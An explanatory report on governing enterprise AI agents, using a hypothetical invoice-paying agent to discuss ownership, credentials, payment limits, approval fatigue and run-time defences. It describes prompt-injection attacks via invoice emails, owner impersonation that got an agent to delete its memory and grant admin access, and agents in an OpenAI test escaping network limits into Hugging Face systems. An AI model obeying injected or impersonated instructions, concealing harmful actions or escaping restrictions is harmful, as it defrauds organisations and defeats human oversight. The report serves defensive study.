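Ana Ruiz can't patch a harness, and nobody should expect her to. The platform team operates the credential, and the finance systems team operates the rule about bank accounts on file. If that rule fails and $4,800 goes to a stranger, the finance systems team has to fix the rule. Ruiz has to explain why the agent was making payments that depended on it, and decide whether the agent should keep making them.

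To do this, she needs to know which controls she is relying on, see evidence that they work, and have the power to act when they don't. Suppose the platform team says it can't fix a faulty connector for two weeks. To own the agent, rather than just take the blame for it, Ruiz must be able to switch it off in the meantime without that team's permission.

Many people seem to be in that position. People Matters reports an IBM survey of 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries, which found that 67% of chief information and technology officers answer for AI systems they don't fully control. IBM sells AI governance software, so it benefits from a figure like that. But ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, released a poll in March with a similar result, in which 56% of more than 3,400 respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after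 a security incident.

### Who holds the role now

The same poll is probably the best evidence on ownership, since ISACA sells training and credentials rather than agent software. ISACA asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error. The most common answer was the board or executives (28%), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18%) and the CISO (13%), while 20% didn't know. The question covered AI systems in general, so the answers may not apply well to agents.

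The Alliance's January survey did ask about agents, and respondents placed responsibility lower in the organisation. When an agent does something unwanted, 28% of organisations hold security or IT responsible, 25% development or engineering, and 18% the business or product owner, while 15% were unsure. Help Net Security names no sponsor for the survey, but Stojan found the same identity figures in an Alliance research note based on vendor-sponsored surveys, so a vendor may well have paid for this one.

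These results are compatible, because asking who is "ultimately responsible" makes people think of the boardroom, and asking about an unwanted action makes them think of whoever runs the software. Neither survey suggests that the business unit usually holds the role.

Vendors' surveys are weaker evidence, and they disagree. In one, reported by TechInformed, the security company Check Point asked who is primarily accountable for AI security risks. The CISO or security team was named by 44% of respondents, a cross-departmental committee by 40%, and the chief information officer or IT leadership by 36%. The figures add up to 120%, so some respondents must have named more than one party.

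Arkose Labs, which sells software for identifying and controlling agents, polled 300 enterprise leaders in February 2026. Of these, 57% had no formal governance controls for agents, according to Stevenson's *97% of Enterprises Expect a Major AI Agent Security Incident*. The Arkose Labs press release (2026) calls ownership of agent risk "fragmented" but gives no figure. *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) from Splunk, which sells security monitoring, found that 78% of 650 CISOs had created dedicated security teams for AI agents. Splunk may have reached unusually well-prepared companies, or some CISOs may have counted a single retitled engineer as a dedicated team.

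Some evidence links clear ownership to confidence. Naidu (2026), in *80% of Optimistic CISOs Rate Leadership’s AI Risk Understanding*, describes an April–May survey of 113 CISOs by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. Among CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk, 74% reported clearly defined ownership of AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists. The sample is small, and the survey measures how CISOs feel rather than how many incidents they have. Good management may also explain both the clear ownership and the optimism.

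### When someone other than the owner gives the order

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, lasting memory, a shared chat server and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The study uses "owner" more narrowly than the register above, to mean the person who set up an agent and controls its permissions. Everyone else is a "non-owner".

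The agents often obeyed non-owners. In one case, a researcher told an agent a secret by email and then pressed it to delete the message. It had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting its whole email set-up and did so after she approved twice. Its owner had to reinstall the agent's email connection, and the secret was still in the online mailbox. In another case, an agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.

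Impersonation also worked. When a researcher changed his display name to the owner's in an existing conversation, the agent detected that the user ID was different and refused. But when he opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent accepted him as its owner, deleted its memory and configuration files at his request, and gave him administrative access.

Shapira and colleagues consider several parties who might be at fault for the email reset, including the non-owner who made the request, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted powers, and the model provider. They leave open whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the triggering user or the deploying organisation, but say that builders and deployers should at least explain what human oversight exists and what it can realistically achieve.

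The study aimed to show that such failures can happen and didn't measure how often they do. Its agents had far looser permissions than a payment agent should have, and they resisted some attacks, including more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. But it shows why the register needs a field for who may instruct an agent, and why a display name shouldn't be enough to prove that authority.

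Responsibility is also easier to assign inside a single company than Shapira and colleagues make it look, because different people can answer for different things. Suppose a salesman asks the invoice agent to rush a payment to a friend's firm, and it does. The salesman answers for making the request, and Ruiz answers for letting the agent take orders from the sales department. The company normally answers to outsiders for both of them, subject to the law and its contracts.

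### Agents that hand work to other agents

Naming an owner gets harder when the deployer splits a job among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programming agents. All ran on Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the task tested which goal the agents would sacrifice.

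Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points with two other models, and 5 or less with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

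The problem was largely what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to discover that it was missing patients, or to fix it when they did. In a statistical analysis, those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker on the news task.

Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programming agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help either. This is a reason to worry about making a committee jointly responsible, although a committee of people may do better than these programs did. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked for three of the five models in the sepsis task. The most reliable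 remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the managing agent.

The experiment covered only one company's models, and Anthropic's fellowship programme supported it. The safety lead was an AI agent, so it is no substitute for a human owner. But the finding applies fairly directly to the invoice agent. The deployer could split it into one agent that reads emails, one that matches orders and one that pays, with Ruiz still accountable for all three. It could then make the paying agent responsible for checking the whole transaction, give it the rules in writing and let it refuse.

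### How ownership breaks down

Suppose Ruiz leaves in May and nobody updates the register. The agent has its own account, so it keeps paying invoices with nobody responsible for it. If it had been running under her login, it would have stopped when the company closed her account, and people would have noticed when suppliers complained. When an owner leaves, the company should therefore review every agent that person owned and put the deputy in charge until a new owner accepts the job.

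Shared accounts make actions hard to trace even when the owner is still there. If two employees and three agents all use an account called "finance-bot", and it pays $4,800 to a stranger, the log will record only the account name, so Ruiz won't know whether to question a colleague or stop an agent. Disabling the account would lock out all five. In the Arkose Labs poll, only 26% of leaders were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

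Alerts can fail without anyone noticing. The second company's platform might correctly flag a changed bank account but email the warning to Ruiz's old address. In *Agents of Chaos*, a non-owner set two agents to reply to each other, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process). Those tokens would have cost very little, but an unattended payment agent could do much more damage in nine days. The deployer can easily check that alerts reach someone by sending a test alert every month and seeing whether anyone on the register's list responds.

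## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

Ana Ruiz can take responsibility for the invoice agent more comfortably if it can't do much harm. How much harm it can do depends first on whose access it uses. The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it an employee's login.

### Why borrowing an employee's login fails

If the agent logged in as Ruiz, it would have all of her access, including to supplier contracts and staff expenses that it doesn't need for paying invoices. The company couldn't shut the agent out without shutting her out too. Worse, the rule that a person must approve payments above $5,000 would stop working. The accounting system can't distinguish Ruiz from a program using her login, so the agent could request a $9,000 payment and then approve it.

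OpenAI therefore advises companies to give agents identities of their own, and to record which person each agent is working for.

A separate account with a fixed key solves only part of the problem, because anyone who copies the key can use it, it usually lasts a long time, and it doesn't identify who is using it. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), engineers at Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, call such keys an "antipattern" for agents. They describe a better method that relies mostly on existing standards.

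### From an identity to a single payment

Suppose a clerk in accounts payable starts the agent each morning by asking it to process the overnight invoices.

The agent must first prove which agent it is. The platform checks that the expected software is running in the expected place, then issues a workload identity (a "workload" is a running program). This identity consists of a fixed name and a cryptographic credential that proves the name is genuine. The credential expires quickly and the platform renews it automatically, so a stolen copy works only briefly.

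A workload identity doesn't show what job the agent is doing, or for whom. When the clerk logs in and makes her request, the company's systems create a task token, which records the clerk, the agent, the purpose and the limits of the job.

The agent then exchanges the task token for narrower credentials at an authorization server, the software that decides who gets access to what. Each credential works for a few minutes, on one system, for one kind of action. One lets the agent read the invoice mailbox and another lets it make payments in the accounting system, but neither gives it access to payroll.

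When the agent requests a $1,200 payment, the accounting system can now identify both the invoice agent and the clerk it is acting for, and use both in deciding whether to allow the payment. Tallam argues that authority may shrink but should never grow as it passes down such a chain. If the clerk may pay up to $2,000 and the agent up to $5,000, the agent may pay only up to $2,000 when it works for her. Otherwise she could use the agent to make payments the company doesn't trust her to make.

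Kasselman and colleagues also describe transaction tokens, which a system can pass between its internal parts in place of the agent's credential. Each token is tied to one transaction, including details such as the amount, so someone who found one in a log file couldn't use it to make a larger payment.

The model should never receive any of these credentials. The harness or connector attaches them after the model has produced its request. A malicious email then can't make the model reveal a key, although it may still make the model request a payment.

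The last step is revocation, which means cancelling access before it expires. OpenAI warns that this is separate from stopping the agent. A credential that the invoice agent has already passed to another service may still work after the agent is stopped, and payments already under way may continue after the credential is cancelled. The security team needs to do both, then check that the accounting system has stopped accepting requests.

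Some agents run on a schedule, without a person starting them. They can obtain access in their own name, but investigators will then see only the agent's identity in the log and will need the register to find the person responsible.

### Which identity standards are finished

Most of this uses OAuth 2.0, the established standard behind the screens that ask whether one app may use your account on another. It lets a person grant limited access without sharing a password, and its access tokens can identify both the agent and the person it is working for. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that OAuth was designed for software that behaves more predictably than agents do.

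The standards specific to agents are still drafts. By September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, had adopted the proposal from Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a draft of its own. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual proposal by an Anthropic engineer, adapts the same framework to platforms that host many agents for each customer. A deployer can reasonably demand OAuth and short-lived credentials from a supplier today, but should be sceptical of any claim that a product meets "the" standard for agent identity, because no such standard is finished.

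### Limits that hold whatever the model decides

None of this would have stopped the $4,800 payment to a stranger, because the agent's credential was valid. The deployer also needs limits that still work when the model is fooled or makes a mistake.

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can use. The invoice agent needs to reach only the model, the mailbox and the accounting system, so its sandbox can block everything else. Blocking matters even for an agent that only reads web pages, because an attacker can get the agent to open a web address that contains company data. Requesting the page sends that data to the attacker's server.

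Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. A sandbox also can't catch an improper payment, because the agent is supposed to have access to the accounting system.

Payment limits therefore belong in the accounting system. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. If the harness enforced the $5,000 limit, a fault in the harness could remove it, and anyone who found another route to the accounting system could bypass it. A limit in the accounting system applies to every request, whatever software sent it.

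Irreversible actions, such as making large payments or deleting records, should need a person's approval. The request should show the approver what will happen, as in "Pay $12,400 to Harlow Ltd, into an account added yesterday" rather than "Allow access to Accounting?" Kasselman and colleagues add that clicking "yes" in the agent's own window shouldn't count as authorisation. The authorization server should send the request directly to the person, for example through a phone notification, and issue the permission itself. Otherwise a compromised harness could falsely report that someone had agreed.

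How well these limits work depends heavily on how carefully they are written. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested four kinds of automatic check against 33 working variants of an attack. A list of permitted tools let 27 through. Simple checks on the details of each request let 18 through, and more careful versions let 6 through. A check tied to the specific task let one through.

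They also ran the task-specific check with two small open models that were very easy to fool. The models requested the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but only 1.3% and 7.7% of attacks succeeded, so most of the protection clearly didn't come from the models. The attacks didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

### The rule against combining three capabilities

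*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Such an agent can read an attacker's instructions, collect the company's secrets and send them out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents this attack.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three capabilities in any one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing anything or communicating externally. The third capability includes making payments. The rule applies until someone can reliably detect prompt injection. An agent that needs all three capabilities should be supervised, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

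The invoice agent needs all three. It reads email from strangers, looks at supplier records and makes payments. The deployer could let it read email only from known suppliers, but an attacker who broke into a supplier's mailbox could still send it email. Without the supplier records and purchase orders, the agent couldn't check the invoices. It could prepare payments for a person to release, but then a person would once again have to look at every invoice.

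Meta's exception is probably the best option. The accounting system can validate each payment without relying on the model if it pays only against an open purchase order, once per order, and only into a bank account on file. These checks don't prevent leaks, so the deployer should also make sure the agent can't send email.

Meta says its rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent that reads only email from trusted suppliers would satisfy the rule but could still pay the same bill twice.

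### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates instructions from data. One model sees only the trusted request and turns it into a short program. A second model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the security rules before each action.

For the invoice agent, the program might take the order number and amount from the email, look up the order, find the supplier's bank account in the supplier records, and pay. The second model would read the $4,800 invoice, including the hidden line about a new bank account, but that line would have no effect because the program takes the account number from the supplier records. If the first model had mistakenly written a program that took the account number from the email, a rule against paying into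 accounts named in emails would have blocked the payment.

The protection depends on the trusted request containing no false details. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested a related design that checks where the details of each request came from. In one experiment, all five unauthorised requests that got past the full set of checks came from a single task, in which the user's own instructions gave the attacker's account as that of a "new landlord". A deployer could face the same problem if a forged letter convinced a clerk to change a supplier's bank details. The agent would then be working correctly when it sent every later payment to the attacker, because the attacker's account would be the one on file. Changes to bank details need a separate check, such as a phone call to a number the company already had.

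### What the limits cost in completed tasks

Restrictions like these also stop some legitimate work. Researchers usually measure how much by counting how many office tasks an agent completes with and without the defence when no attack is present. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on two such sets of tasks. The jobs in AgentDojo are fairly contained and cover areas such as banking and travel, while those in AgentDyn are more open-ended. The designs included Progent, which checks each request against rules that a model writes for the task, and ROPE, which allows a sensitive detail only if it traces back to the user.

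| Design | Tasks and model | Completed without it | Completed with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, original test | 84% | 77% | Cited by Aljumaily and colleagues |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% | Li and colleagues |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 64.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 6.7% | Ma and colleagues |
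| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | Ma and colleagues |

Li and colleagues invented ToolFence, and Ma is also the lead author of ROPE, so those two rows deserve some suspicion. CaMeL's results also vary widely between tests. Agents using it completed 7 fewer tasks in every 100 in the original test, and 23 fewer in Li and colleagues' test. In the second test, CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack but took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 1.6 times for ToolFence. An invoice that used to take ten seconds would take over two minutes with CaMeL, which hardly matters if the bill is due in 30 days but would matter if a customer were waiting on the phone.

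Ma and colleagues found that Progent lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points on the contained tasks but left the agent almost useless on the open-ended ones. *NOMOS* (2026) reports a 16.7-point drop in task completion on 16 banking tasks, while successful attacks fell from 46.5% to 5.6%.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports the least encouraging results. It adapted both ideas to agents that type commands into a computer. A check modelled on CaMeL barely changed how often attacks succeeded, and an adapted version of Progent cut completed tasks by 64–75% on three of four models. *INFUSE* did not test the full systems, but deployers are likely to adapt them too.

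The invoice agent's loss of performance would probably be towards the low end of the range. It does one narrow job repeatedly, so a person can write and test its rules once instead of having a model write new ones for each request. Narrow instructions also make attacks less likely to work. Ma and colleagues found that, under a standard attack with no defence, GPT-4o-mini followed the attacker's instructions 87.5% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to a document or web page, and 43.3% of the time when the user had spelled out the whole task. Most of these tests used small or older models, so a deployer should measure the loss on its own invoices.

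### Working out the blast radius

An agent's blast radius is the harm it could still do with every limit working. It is worth calculating because a limit that sounds strict may not restrict the total loss.

Suppose, for illustration, that the only limit on the invoice agent is $5,000 a payment. It can make 40 payments an hour, and people take two hours to notice that something is wrong. Its exposure is:

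$5,000 × 40 payments an hour × 2 hours = $400,000

Now suppose the accounting system also caps this agent's payments at $50,000 a day. The exposure falls to $50,000, however fast the agent works. Without the cap, someone would have to notice the problem within 15 minutes to keep the loss that low.

The cap has to be enforced outside the agent and apply to the combined total across all its copies. If the platform runs three copies and each has its own $50,000 daily allowance, they could lose $150,000 a day. A $50,000 cap that resets at midnight would allow a loss of $100,000 between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., but a rolling 24-hour limit would prevent this. A daily cap doesn't limit the total loss if nobody notices the problem for a week, so detection still matters.

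A cap can also block genuine payments. At $1,200 an invoice, a $50,000 cap would stop the agent after 41 payments, or about an hour's work at full speed. Ruiz should therefore base the cap on what the company pays on a busy day. An attacker could also use up the allowance to delay genuine payments, although that is much better than losing $400,000.

Paying only into accounts on file would reduce what a thief could take, but the company would still have to recover any duplicate payments from its suppliers. None of these limits would help if the agent leaked confidential prices. OpenAI points out that a disclosure can't always be undone, so the blast radius should include what an agent can read as well as what it can spend.

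### When people approve everything

Approval is the weakest of these limits, because people get used to clicking "yes". The Frontier Model Forum worries that some approval steps create only an illusion of oversight. The best measurements come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 97% of its requests for permission.

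Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove much. But Anthropic also had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake had no consequences for them. An accounts clerk who approves payments for a living may well be more careful, but I wouldn't rely on one who has already approved 50 that day.

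One remedy is to ask people for approval less often. If the accounting system automatically rejects payments that match no purchase order, people need to review only unusual cases. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. People seem to pay more attention when there is something to think about, although the plans may just be wrong more often.

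Another way to limit an agent is to cap how many times it can ask for approval. If a reviewer catches 90% of bad requests and an attacker can make 25 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 93%. With three attempts, it is 27%. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, human approval on its own always failed against a fully compromised model that kept asking. Approval helped when fixed limits had already blocked the worst actions, and a cap on requests restored some protection where approval was the only defence. The researchers assumed how reviewers would behave and didn't test real ones.

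### When limits drive staff to other tools

OpenAI warns that staff may go back to unapproved tools if the approved agent keeps refusing to do things, but it offers no measurements. The closest evidence is from Anthropic, which found that 62% of Claude Code's users had turned off its permission requests or told it to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. So people do get around controls that interrupt them, at least within an approved tool. Tight limits could plausibly also push them to unapproved tools, but no one has measured this.

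This is a better argument against constant interruptions than against limits. Most staff will never notice a daily cap in the accounting system, and they can't turn it off. When a limit blocks something, OpenAI recommends telling people which limit it was and what would justify an exception. People are more likely to build their own agent if an exception takes a month than if it takes an hour.

Limits in the accounting system can also cover agents that the company doesn't know about. If the assistant who secretly runs an agent on her laptop let it make payments under her login, the accounting system would apply the same limits to the agent as to her. But those limits wouldn't stop the agent from reading her mailbox and sending the contents elsewhere.

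## Detecting and blocking attacks while the agent runs

Even a tightly limited agent can do some harm. The invoice agent has to read email from strangers and pay suppliers, and sooner or later someone will email it an attack. Run-time controls are meant to catch that attack while the agent is working, and they can act at several points between the email and the payment.

| Control | Where it sits | What it might do about the $4,800 invoice |
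|---|---|---|
| Training against injection | In the model itself | Make the model disregard the hidden line about a new bank account |
| Classifier | Before, after or inside the model | Flag the email as a probable attack |
| Gateway | Between the harness and the tools | Refuse a payment request that names an unfamiliar account |
| Sequence detection | Alongside the agent, using a record of the whole session | Raise an alarm because an account number from an email turned up in a payment |

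### Training the model to resist

A model provider can give a model thousands of practice tasks in which a document contains an injected instruction, and adjust the model after each attempt so that it becomes more likely to stick to the original task. The Frontier Model Forum suggests training systems against simulated attackers in this way. Some developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the deployer's instructions above those of users and outsiders.

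This resistance comes with the model, so it needs no extra software and can work against attacks that nobody has written a rule for. But it is not guaranteed, and nobody can list the injected instructions that the model would still follow. The invoice agent's deployer can improve it only by choosing a different model or waiting for a new version.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier is a program, often a small model, that reads text and scores how likely it is to be an attack. The operator sets a threshold, and any text that scores above it is blocked or sent to a person for review. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, such as genuine invoices.

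An input classifier checks the email before the model reads it, and an output classifier checks what the model produces before other software acts on it. The Forum also describes classifiers that examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. These require access to the model's internals, so the deployer would have to rely on the first company for them.

Developers train classifiers on known attacks, so they may miss new kinds of attack. How much a classifier helps also depends heavily on its version, so a supplier's assurance that it has one doesn't tell a buyer how well it works. Anthropic tested the safeguards around its models when they browse the web, using an automated attacker that adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with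 the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The old safeguards did very little for Opus 4.5, while the improved ones stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

### Gateways that check each tool call

A gateway is a checkpoint that an agent's requests to models and tools must pass through. Many gateways handle the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to data and software. According to the Agent Security Index, an online catalogue of security tools, MCP gateways control which tools an agent can reach.

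The invoice agent's harness would send the payment request to the gateway instead of directly to the connector. The gateway would identify the agent, check the request against its rules, then forward it, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. It would also log the decision.

Some of those rules are fixed. For example, a product from the networking company Cisco lets companies restrict certain agent tasks to business hours, which leaves attackers less time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Cisco also says the product can identify risks by "analyzing intent". Unlike a time-of-day rule, which always gives the same answer, a judgement about intent is an estimate, usually by another model, and is sometimes wrong. In Anthropic's test, Claude Code's automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands and let the rest through.

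A gateway gives the deployer one place to set rules for many agents, but it can't check requests that go around it. The accounts assistant's unapproved agent would probably never send requests through it. For the same reason, the accounting system should enforce the $5,000 limit even if the gateway does too.

A gateway that judges each call separately can miss a leak made up of individually permitted steps, which is the same weakness Tallam identified in access control.

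### Detection over a sequence of steps

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test got around restrictions on internet access, found exposed credentials and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had access for about two and a half days. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, and most looked like ordinary operations, according to Antipov's *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру* (2026).

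Cisco released Project Quarry, a free, open-source detection tool, in October 2026. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a rule language for detecting attacks that emerge only across a series of harmless-looking actions.

Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* describes a Quarry rule for detecting credential theft. Quarry raises an alert if an agent reads a credentials file and then sends a request to an outside server within four steps. The agent may do either one alone.

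Quarry turns each rule into a finite automaton, a mechanism that moves from one state to another as events arrive. In this example, reading the file moves the rule from "waiting" to "ready". If the agent makes an outside request in the next four steps, this triggers the alert. Otherwise, the rule goes back to "waiting". A longer window would catch slower thefts, but it would also flag more requests that are harmless.

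A rule can combine exact checks like this with classifiers and language models, which assess whether text looks like a malicious instruction. When a rule matches, Quarry returns the specific actions that triggered it, so a reviewer doesn't have to search the whole log. Goodtech compares Quarry to Snort and YARA, which gave security teams a common way to write rules for network traffic and malicious files.

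Antipov notes that Quarry doesn't replace access control. It can analyse saved logs or a running agent, but other software has to act on its findings by sending a warning, blocking the action or quarantining it. Cisco used the published timeline of the Hugging Face incident to work out where Quarry might have detected the agents, which is much easier when you already know what they did. It hasn't tested Quarry on the logs from the incident.

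A good rule for the invoice agent would raise an alert when the account number in a payment request appears in an email but not in the supplier records. A broader rule that raised an alert whenever the agent read an outside email and then made a payment would catch the attack, but it would also flag every invoice, because reading emails and making payments is the agent's job.

Quarry's rules cover only one session, so they could also miss memory poisoning if the false note was written in an earlier session and has no label showing its source. Researchers are working on similar designs, including *Tether* (2026), a formally verified policy engine that tracks an agent's earlier actions.

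### What large attack competitions found

The best evidence on how well models resist attacks comes from public competitions, in which hundreds of people attack them for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports one with almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, which are now well out of date. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of target. When the organisers reran a selected set of attacks, the success rate against most models was close to 100% within ten tries.

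A later competition is more relevant to the invoice agent because it tested only indirect injection, where the attack is in something the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and usually also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to the user. An invoice agent that failed this test might pay a thief and then tell Ruiz it had processed the morning's invoices normally.

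About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The provider and its training methods seemed to matter more.

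Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that called tools, as the invoice agent does, and 2.5% of the time against agents that wrote software.

Attacks that work on one model also often work on others. Of 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, between 44% and 81% succeeded on the other models. One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. So an attack that works on a rival's product may also work on the deployer's.

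Real attacks could succeed more or less often than these percentages suggest. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause, which a stranger emailing the invoice agent normally wouldn't. But they could plant text in only one place and the agent had only one turn, so the competition didn't test attacks that build up over several exchanges. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

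Several companies whose models were in the competition helped sponsor it, and some of their staff are co-authors. But the organisers hid the models' names from participants, and the results embarrassed some sponsors.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

Many defences look excellent when their inventors test them on a fixed list of old attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that such lists are flawed because their attacks never change in response to the defence. A real attacker can see what failed and try something else.

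*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Some were defences against prompt injection, and others were against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model. The attacks included automated searches and attempts by more than 500 people in an online competition. Most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

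This is strong evidence against trusting a low score on a fixed test, though it doesn't show that every filter fails 90% of the time in use. The researchers gave attackers plenty of computing power, and in some tests full access to the model's inner workings, to find out whether each defence could fail rather than how much effort it would take. Someone sending fake invoices has less computing power and less access to the model. But a fraudster who stands to make $50,000 has reason to put in quite a lot of effort, and may be able to copy an existing attack.

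### What providers' own tests report

Model providers publish test results in system cards, the long documents released with new models. Anthropic's cards from the past year show a large improvement, but also that results depend heavily on the test. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat, and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is the security firm that ran the competition with 464 participants.

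| Claude model | Test | Attacker's success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% in 1 attempt, 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Writing software | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% in 1 attempt, 78.6% in 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 57.1% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
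| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test | 5.5% in 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 2.0% in 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack when writing software, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it was operating a screen. A deployer therefore needs results for the kind of work its agent does, and none of these tests involved an invoice mailbox.

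Opus 5 failed in none of the 129 scenarios, which is impressive. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent might meet, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (at 95% confidence). Real attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so the rate in practice could be higher.

Newer models aren't always better on every test. The *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to earlier models on attacks of this kind and pointed to its record result on Gray Swan's benchmark. Both can be accurate, since a model can improve on one test and get worse on another.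 Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark for indirect injection.

### How a 99% filter fails

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks, and someone sends the invoice agent 200 of them. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. So the chance that at least one succeeds is:

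1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

If a filter stops 99% of attacks, an attacker has an even chance of getting at least one through in 69 attempts, and sending 69 emails costs almost nothing. With a filter that stopped 99.9%, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 18%, which is much better but still high for an agent that can make payments.

Attempts usually aren't independent, though. If each attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would have succeeded within ten attempts 38% of the time and within 100 attempts 99% of the time. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. Some kinds of attack probably failed almost every time while others worked quickly, so trying again helped less than the simple formula predicts.

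If the 99% filter always stops 99 of every 100 attack designs and never stops the other one, an attacker who sends 200 copies of one randomly chosen design has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who sends 200 different designs, also chosen at random, has about an 87% chance of getting at least one through. That design would then work on every later invoice and against every other company with the same filter.

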